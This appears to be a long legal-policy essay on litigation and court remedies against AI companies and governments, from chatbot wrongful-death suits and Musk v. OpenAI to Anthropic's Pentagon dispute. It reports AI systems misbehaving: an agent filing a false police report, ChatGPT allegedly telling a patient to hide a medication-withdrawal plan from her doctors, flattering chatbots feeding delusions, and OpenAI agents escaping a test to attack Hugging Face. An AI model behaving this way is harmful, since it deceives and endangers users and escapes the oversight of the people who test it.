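*Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* (Hindustan Times) reports that the nonprofits want a court order barring those companies from developing more advanced models. They quote the companies' leaders on the danger and point to harm already done, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. They sued in California state court, so they don't need federal standing. But since 2004, private claimants under the state's Unfair Competition Law have had to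 show they lost money or property. The nonprofits' most likely route to standing is a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that let a doctors' association sue because it had diverted staff time to fighting an insurer's policy. Even if they get standing, they will have to persuade a trial judge to restrict five of the world's richest companies over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet.

Clapper makes it hard for a person who suspects that an agency is using AI to watch her to sue, because the agency won't tell her whether it is. Four months after that decision, Edward Snowden leaked an order showing that the government was collecting Verizon customers' call records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could challenge the program. Without a leak, plaintiffs need officials to reveal the surveillance themselves. In 2025,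 unions sued the Trump administration over its use of social media surveillance in immigration enforcement, a case summarized in Tech Justice Law's *October 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). The unions had an easier start because officials had publicly announced that they were revoking visas over people's posts.

Suing an AI company that helps the agency may fail for a different reason. Congress could give the company immunity, as it did for phone companies in 2008. AT&T customers had sued in 2006 over the company's alleged part in warrantless wiretapping, and a judge let the case go ahead, but the case ended after Congress acted.

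A rival company that has lost sales can show its injury in dollars, but to sue under antitrust law it must also prove antitrust injury. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), bowling alley operators sued a manufacturer that had bought failing alleys nearby and kept them open. The operators would have earned more if those alleys had closed, but the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not compensate a business for facing more competition. OpenAI would therefore have no antitrust claim if Google won over its customers with a better product, but it might have one if Google punished customers for also paying OpenAI.

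Rivals may do more for safety through the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets businesses, but not consumers, sue over false advertising. If a company advertised that outside experts had tested its agents when none had, a competitor that lost customers because of the claim could sue.

### Arbitration and deadlines

In arbitration, a private decision-maker hears the dispute out of public view, usually with a limited exchange of documents and almost no right of appeal. Federal law requires courts to enforce most agreements to arbitrate. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to a charge of about $30 on a phone that the company had advertised as free. The Supreme Court let AT&T enforce a clause that stopped them from suing together with other customers. Few people will pay a lawyer thousands of dollars to recover $30, so a clause like this can end a dispute even if a million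 customers have claims worth $30 million in total.

Since 2023, OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions, with 30 days to opt out. Such clauses mainly bind the people who accepted them. Minors can generally cancel contracts, and California courts usually let relatives bring their own wrongful death claims even if the dead person had agreed to arbitrate. Companies still try to enforce the clauses in such cases. A Texas mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, had forced her into arbitration. The company had argued that her son accepted its terms at 15 and that they capped its liability at $100.

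Microsoft also sought arbitration when ChatGPT users accused it of undermining OpenAI by requiring OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge refused to send the dispute to arbitration but threw out the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The subscribers who accuse four AI companies of agreeing to slow down have also kept their case together so far, as a judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the others (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

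The deadline to sue depends on the claim. Californians generally have two years to sue over a wrongful death and four under the Unfair Competition Law. For many claims, the period begins only when the claimant discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. This helps people whom an AI company has harmed in secret, but those who suspected something early and waited may run out of time.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

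Product liability claims are attractive to bereaved families because a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But product liability law developed around physical goods like cars and ladders, and AI companies argue that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

The leading ruling comes from the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024, moments after telling a Character.AI chatbot that he would "come home right now". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her case. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge treated the app as a product if the alleged defect lies in its design, but not if it lies in the ideas or expressions within the app. Under this distinction, a missing age check would be a design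 defect, but a character's gloomy opinions about life would not be, however harmful.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, so it still had a speech defense. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that Google also failed to get out of the case.

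*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and notes that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes the decision. The critics have a point, since a novel that led a reader to suicide would be protected. However, unlike a novel, a chatbot can detect that its user is 14 and adjust its replies. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

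OpenAI now faces the same questions on a larger scale. In February 2026, the order in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought the California suits together. The twelve suits, according to the National Law Review, allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market and that its flattering manner fed delusions and suicidal thoughts. They concern GPT-4o, and a single San Francisco court now handles the pretrial work, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. By July there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more, including the Habib suit, on a single day in October.

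Some of these families present a complaint about a chatbot's words as a complaint about its design. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after stopping her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT wrote her a 25-day schedule for coming off it and told her to keep the plan from her doctors. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI's published rules for its models prevent users from overriding the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but give less weight to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents say this shows that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. OpenAI calls the case heartbreaking and says it has since discontinued the model.

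The argument is weaker when the chatbot supplied ordinary facts. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in 2025, and three suits allege that ChatGPT helped him. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow in the litigation replied that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If library books contain the same facts, OpenAI has a good argument, unless the gunman's questions revealed his plan.

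Some claimants never used the chatbot that they say harmed them. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. In April 2026, a federal judge let a suit over his death proceed alongside a separate suit over his mother's, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That same month, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Within days, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

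European claimants will soon have fewer issues to argue in court, because EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a revised directive that treats software as a product. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm and requires courts to presume a defect if a company withholds evidence it was supposed to disclose.

### Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk gave it $38 million in its early years. He left in 2018. The next year, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and formed a partnership with Microsoft. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and sued again in federal court in August.

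Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. Money given for a particular charitable purpose must be used for that purpose, and Musk argued that he had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He also accused its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no such commitment and that he had pushed for a for-profit arm. Donors usually cannot sue over how a charity spends their gifts, because state attorneys general enforce charitable trusts. Musk therefore needed to prove a specific promise. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a jury must decide whether Altman had made one, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

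The trial in Musk's case against OpenAI lasted three weeks. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, reverse OpenAI's restructuring, and make OpenAI pay its nonprofit arm more than $130 billion (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took about 90 minutes to find unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims.

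Musk had three years to bring the trust claim, so he could not sue over anything before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The cutoffs for the other claims were August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jurors found that Musk had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He is right that nobody decided whether OpenAI broke its promises. But investors had put billions into the for-profit arm by the time he sued, and a donor who knew what was happening could have objected before they invested.

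The case shows that a rival can afford a two-year legal fight with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which few donors could. The trial also made public hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes, including Brockman's diaries and messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together.

Musk's motives hurt the case. OpenAI's lawyer called it "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and its timing made that easy to believe. A rival tends to sue when a lawsuit helps its business, which may be years after the public needed one. It can also settle on terms that help only itself. If Musk had won, the $130 billion would have gone to the nonprofit, which might have benefited the public, but xAI would also have gained if its main competitor had lost its chief executive.

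xAI also lost when it sued on its own behalf. It accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI staff, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to take the secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI has appealed.

### What two attorneys general got from OpenAI

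While Musk was suing, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, were examining the same restructuring. They did not need to prove that anyone had been promised anything. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general also has ten years to sue over a charitable trust, while Musk had three.

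Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, but they could not compel him to act. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". By then, under pressure from both officials, it had agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025, both attorneys general accepted a revised plan in return for commitments.

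The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of OpenAI's commitments to the state. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI has to give Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days' notice before a change of control or mission, and he can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior staff also have to be available to meet his office every quarter. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

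Only Bonta can take OpenAI to court over these terms, but that makes them an enforceable check, unlike the company's own charter. The terms also have gaps. The nonprofit's control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board may give them up. Only two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety committee's chair, have to stay off the for-profit company's board, so the others can sit on both boards and oversee themselves. The agreement names Zico Kolter as chair. He co-founded Gray Swan, whose public tracker gave an OpenAI model its best score for not cheating. The recitals credit OpenAI with bringing thousands of jobs and tax revenue to California, which give the state a reason to go easy on it.

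In *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters, 2025), critics said the agreement was full of holes. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in 2026, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business.

The events of 2026 give Weissman some support. The safety committee's power to halt releases did not prevent OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, because the models escaped from an internal test, not a released product. The agreement entitled Bonta to regular meetings and timely information, but in September he opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena.

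### Suing on behalf of others

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His complaint, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 to the public. A private claimant normally cannot get admissions like these before suing.

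Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law, as the nonprofits do, but he doesn't have to show that his office lost money. He also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. This doctrine suits harm spread across many people far better than the federal standing test does. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified.

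Other states have used consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, a request that was still pending in mid-November. On October 14, eight more states accused OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, following an approach that had won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Some of them also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. Suits about teenagers and chatbots have thus become a way to raise fears of catastrophe in state courts, where the states don't have to show that any citizen's death is imminent.

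The drawback is that one elected official decides whether to sue, whom to sue and when to settle. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and 42 had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. Someone whose attorney general isn't interested in suing, or hopes to attract a new data center, can't force a lawsuit.

In the European Union, consumer groups can sue without waiting for an official to act. Since 2023, the Representative Actions Directive has let approved groups ask a court to stop a company from breaking certain EU laws, including the EU's privacy law and now the AI Act, without proving that any consumer lost money. They can also seek compensation. Dutch law goes further and lets a nonprofit foundation claim damages for every affected resident who doesn't opt out.

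These groups get into court more easily than the American nonprofits, but they can still lose. In May 2025, a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts. The court took the case without asking which users Meta had harmed, but ruled for Meta before the training began.

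## What a court can order

Unlike customers and rivals, a judge can make an AI company open its files, pay for harm, stop a practice or even sell part of its business.

### Documents and testimony

In a federal civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, as long as the burden of producing them is proportionate to the stakes. Each side can also question up to ten witnesses under oath before trial, for up to seven hours each, and more with the judge's permission. If a company destroys emails to keep them from the other side, the judge can rule against it for that reason alone.

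The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles, used these rules to get access to ChatGPT's records. In 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected, with some reason, that this invaded the privacy of its users, most of whom had nothing to do with the dispute.

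A claimant usually gets the company's documents only after her case survives a motion to dismiss, so she has to describe the wrongdoing plausibly before she can see the evidence. Judges also let companies mark files as confidential, and a settlement can keep those files out of public view permanently.

### Stopping a practice before trial

Because a case can take years to reach trial, a claimant can ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops the conduct in the meantime. The federal test comes from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), in which environmentalists objected to the Navy's use of sonar in training because it harmed whales and other marine mammals. The claimant has to show that:

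1. she is likely to win the case;
2. she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money can't make good later;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favors her; and
4. the order is in the public interest.

The lower courts in that case had accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that this was too lenient.

Ana might well pass this test. Once an advertiser has bought a profile showing that she is in debt, no payment can make that information private again. A pause would cost the company only some months of sales. Someone trying to stop the release of a dangerous model would find the test harder to pass, because a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening is not likely, however bad it would be.

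In a 1986 case, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner proposed a formula that would treat such a claimant better. A judge should grant the injunction if P × Hc > (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the claimant's chance of winning at trial, Hc is the irreparable harm she would suffer without the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendant would suffer with it. Suppose she has a 30 percent chance of winning, the release carries a 1 percent risk of $100 billion in damage (an expected $1 billion), and delay would cost the company $200 million. The left side is $300 million and the right side is $140 million, so the formula favors an injunction. Under *Winter*, she would probably fail to show either that she is likely to win at trial or that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm.

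California's state judges use an approach closer to Posner's. They weigh the claimant's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on the other. This should help the four nonprofits that have asked a California court to halt the development of more advanced models.

Federal judges also normally require the claimant to post a bond, which covers the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. Few nonprofits could post a bond large enough to cover the losses from a month's delay to a frontier model, but judges sometimes set a token amount in public-interest cases.

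### Making the company pay

Damages compensate people for harm and can also deter companies. If a company earns $100 million from a practice and has a 20 percent chance of being held liable, damages of $300 million cost it an expected $60 million, so the practice is still profitable. The company breaks even when damages are $500 million, which is its gain divided by the chance of liability.

Delay raises that figure. If the company pays five years later and can earn 15 percent a year on the money, $500 million costs it about $249 million in today's terms. The break-even point is then about $1 billion, unless the court adds interest.

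Compensation normally covers only what the victims lost. Where companies often escape liability, punitive damages can make up for the cases in which they pay nothing. The table assumes that the victims lost $100 million, that the company gained the same amount, and that it pays immediately.

| Chance of being held liable | Total damages at break-even | Punitive damages per dollar of compensation |
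|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 million | $1 |
| 20% | $500 million | $4 |
| 10% | $1 billion | $9 |
| 5% | $2 billion | $19 |

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. Punitive damages can therefore make up for a 10 percent chance of liability but usually not for a 5 percent chance, which is a problem for wrongs that are hard to detect. California also requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, so a merely careless company doesn't face punitive damages there.

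Congress can avoid some of these problems by fixing damages in advance. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, and the owner doesn't have to prove any loss. Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over about 500,000 works. The maximum for that many works would have been $75 billion. Most people injured by an AI system have no comparable statute.

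### Harm larger than the company

Liability also deters less when a company could do more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payout is at most $0.5 billion. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent expected harm worth five times its cost. Punitive damages don't help, because the company would have nothing left to pay them with. Even a company worth $500 billion would face only half of the expected harm.

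The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If the same recklessness creates a 50 percent chance of a minor accident, a $20 billion award, which the company could afford, would have an expected cost of $10 billion. But if the accident did $100 million of damage, the award would be 200 times the compensation, far above the ratio the Supreme Court normally accepts.

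Compulsory insurance would also make a company pay before a disaster. An insurer has reason to inspect its clients and charge the careless ones more. However, if the 1 percent risk recurred every year, a premium that covered it would be at least $10 billion a year, a fifth of the company's value, and no insurer could pay a trillion-dollar claim.

Nuclear power posed a similar problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each American plant operator buys private insurance, and all of them have to contribute if any plant has a serious accident. The insurance and contributions together would raise about $16 billion, or 1.6 percent of the cost of the AI disaster in the example. Still, if AI companies had to pay for each other's accidents, each would have a financial reason to care how safely its rivals worked.

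Rules set in advance don't depend on what a company can pay afterwards. A law could require the $2 billion precaution, and if a company skipped it, a court could stop the company before anyone was hurt. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than such rules when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and that it costs less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. He argued that rules work better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would often escape being sued. Both are true of a trillion-dollar AI disaster, which favors rules. But the officials who write them have to know which precautions work, and AI developers often don't know that themselves.

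### Changing what the company does

A company that has paid damages may still own something valuable that it built by breaking the law. The FTC dealt with this in its case against Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app called Ever. It alleged that the company had turned on facial recognition for most users without asking them, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos and videos. The commission approved the settlement on May 6, 2021, according to *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear). Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter reasoned that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from "any algorithm developed using it" (quoted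 by the law firm Mintz, 2024).

An order to delete a model can be a much stronger deterrent than a fine. A company that spent $1 billion training a model partly on stolen data would lose the whole model, including what the model learned from lawful data. Officials may hesitate to order deletion because it is so severe. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, deleting its own copy achieves little.

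The FTC has become less willing to demand deletion. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called data and algorithm deletion "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the commission announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition models. The settlement didn't require OkCupid to pay or delete anything.

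Clarifai then said it had deleted three million photos, which it had received about 12 years earlier, and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The FTC has also set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing company, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the agency to review past orders and seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

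Judges can also require a company to admit an outside monitor. After finding in 2013 that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices, Judge Denise Cote appointed a lawyer to monitor its antitrust compliance for two years. Apple fought the appointment, but it had to pay him and couldn't dismiss him. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might see more of the company's work than he saw of Apple's, but no court has ordered Anthropic to keep them.

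A structural remedy changes the firm itself. In 1911, the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil, which then split into 34 companies. An AI company would be easier to break up in one respect, because two successors could each have a copy of the same model, but they would have to divide its chips and engineers. Judges rarely order breakups, and antitrust cases can take many years.

A party that disobeys an order risks contempt of court. In 2023, Twitter missed a deadline to give prosecutors records from Donald Trump's account. The judge had set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling each day after. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. If it had been two weeks late, it would have owed about $819 million.

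In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over Musk's case against OpenAI, ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple eventually allowed this but tried to keep its revenue by charging a commission of up to 27 percent on the outside purchases. In April 2025, she held the company in contempt and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal charges.

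### Orders against the government

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal courts must "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that is arbitrary or contrary to law. If an agency adopted a rule that let an AI model decide who keeps disability benefits, a judge who found the rule unlawful could cancel it.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) made it less clear whether a court can protect people who haven't sued. Three district judges had barred officials from applying President Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship to anyone in the country. District courts had issued about 25 of these universal injunctions in the first 100 days of Trump's second term. By six votes to three, the Court held that Congress had probably never given federal courts the power to issue them. A judge may give the people who sue "complete relief", but others may benefit only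 incidentally.

*In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) argues that the administration overstates the reach of the CASA ruling. The Court didn't decide whether judges can still set aside an agency's rule for everyone, as they have done for decades. It also accepted that some relief for one person unavoidably helps others, as when a judge orders a neighbor to turn down loud music and the whole street benefits.

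If an agency uses an AI model to scan everyone's social media posts, it can leave out one claimant's posts, so an injunction might protect only her. But if the agency has unlawfully trained a model on everyone's tax records, the claimant can argue that it can't reliably remove her records without retraining the model, and retraining would help everyone else too.

Claimants can also bring a class action. The Congressional Research Service notes that an injunction for a broad enough class can work much like a universal one. The claimants have to show that the class is large, that its members share legal or factual questions, and that its representatives have typical claims and will protect the other members' interests.

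After *CASA*, a federal judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a nationwide class of children and blocked Trump's birthright citizenship order for them. The Supreme Court upheld the injunction on June 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *14th Amendment Guarantees Birthright Protection as Supreme Court Crushes Trump Ban*. CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, striking down Trump's order* reports that six justices found the order unlawful, five of them on constitutional grounds.

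*CASA* may also narrow injunctions against companies, because the Court was interpreting the 1789 statute that gives federal courts their general power to issue injunctions. An AI company's customers could try to sue as a class, but many have accepted terms that forbid class actions.

Judges are especially reluctant to overrule the government on national security. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court found that the Navy's need for realistic sonar training outweighed the environmentalists' interests. Judges would probably show similar deference if someone challenged the military's use of an AI model. The government can also claim that the evidence is a state secret, which sometimes ends the case. Still, judges do not always defer, and federal courts gave conflicting rulings in 2026 when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures against it.

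### Whether officials obey

In *The Federalist 78*, Alexander Hamilton wrote that courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depend on the executive to carry out their rulings. The US marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department.

In the Trump administration's first 15 months, district judges found that it had violated an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had blocked its actions. These figures come from an Associated Press review in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (2026). Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few such violations in the full terms of other recent presidents.

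Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases. In 15 of the 31, a higher court allowed the underlying policy or limited the judge's response to the violation, according to WTOP News' *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration’s defiance of lower court orders* (2026). Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, says these decisions show that the lower judges were overreaching. Even if they were, a party normally has to obey an order until a court lifts it. Judge Patrick Schiltz, a George W. Bush appointee, made this point when he listed 96 orders that immigration officials had violated in 74 Minnesota cases in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Fed Judge Blasts ICE for Violating Nearly 100 Judicial Decrees* (2026).

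Judges normally presume that officials act lawfully and in good faith. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents the conduct that has led courts to stop applying this presumption to the Trump administration. De La Hoz (2026) observes in *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven't Used Yet* that few judges have gone as far as contempt.

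Contempt is a weaker threat against a government than against a company. Taxpayers usually pay any fine on an agency, and a president can pardon an official for criminal contempt, as Trump pardoned the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017. The threat is stronger when a government relies on a private company's model, because a federal injunction also binds anyone who knows of it and actively helps a party violate it. If a judge ordered an agency to stop using a model to choose people for deportation, a supplier that knowingly kept the system running could also be fined.

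### Evidence from 71 countries

La Porta, López-de-Silanes and colleagues (2004), in *Judicial Checks and Balances*, tested whether people are freer in countries with independent judges. They scored judicial independence in 71 countries from 0 to 1, based on how long the top judges in ordinary and administrative courts serve and whether judges' past decisions count as law. The United States scored 1 and Vietnam 0. They measured economic freedom by the security of property rights, how lightly the state regulates new businesses and employment, and how small a share of the largest banks' assets it owns.

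A country with a judicial independence score of 1 had property rights about 2.2 points more secure on a five-point scale than a country with a score of 0. Starting a business there took about eight fewer steps, and the government's share of bank assets was 42 percentage points lower. These differences shrank by roughly a fifth when the economists adjusted for income, latitude and ethnic diversity. Judicial independence was also associated with more political freedom, though less consistently. The power of courts to strike down laws, combined with a constitution that is hard to amend, predicted political freedom better.

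To test whether freer countries simply choose more independent judges, La Porta and colleagues repeated the analysis for 43 former colonies, many of which had inherited their legal systems, and for 44 countries that had not changed their constitutions since 1980. The results held. When they also controlled for whether a country's law came from England, France or elsewhere, only the link with secure property rights remained clear, although some of the others reappeared after they added controls for continents.

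These results are about restraining governments, and economic freedom in this sense includes a company's freedom from regulation. Judges independent enough to protect citizens from the state may also protect AI companies from laws that restrict them.

La Porta and colleagues' index also records formal rules, which may not match what happens in practice. The economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt found in 2003 that judges' independence in practice was associated with faster economic growth, while independence on paper was not. In a 2014 study, James Melton and Tom Ginsburg found that most constitutional protections did little by themselves to make judges independent in practice. Rules on choosing and removing judges did help when a country adopted both. The United States would score the same on the index today as it did in 2004, because the index does not measure whether officials obey judges.

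## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the US government told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Anthropic sued the government and the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors, so the dispute tested both courts and competition.

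### Two limits in a contract

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, which she heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

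Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and to hack adversaries, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while these limits were in force.

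In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make decisions about killing. He also argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance that AI had made possible. For example, the government can lawfully buy many commercial records about Americans, and an AI system could combine them into detailed files on millions of people.

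In a January 9 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the new clause added to every Pentagon AI contract. At a meeting on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, though the second implied that it was essential.

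Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, Trump posted his order to the agencies. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a firm making engines for the Air Force from using Claude to write its marketing emails. Anthropic still had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal designations. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

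### The case in California

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and disputes under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9. The San Francisco suit covered both social media posts and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 law.

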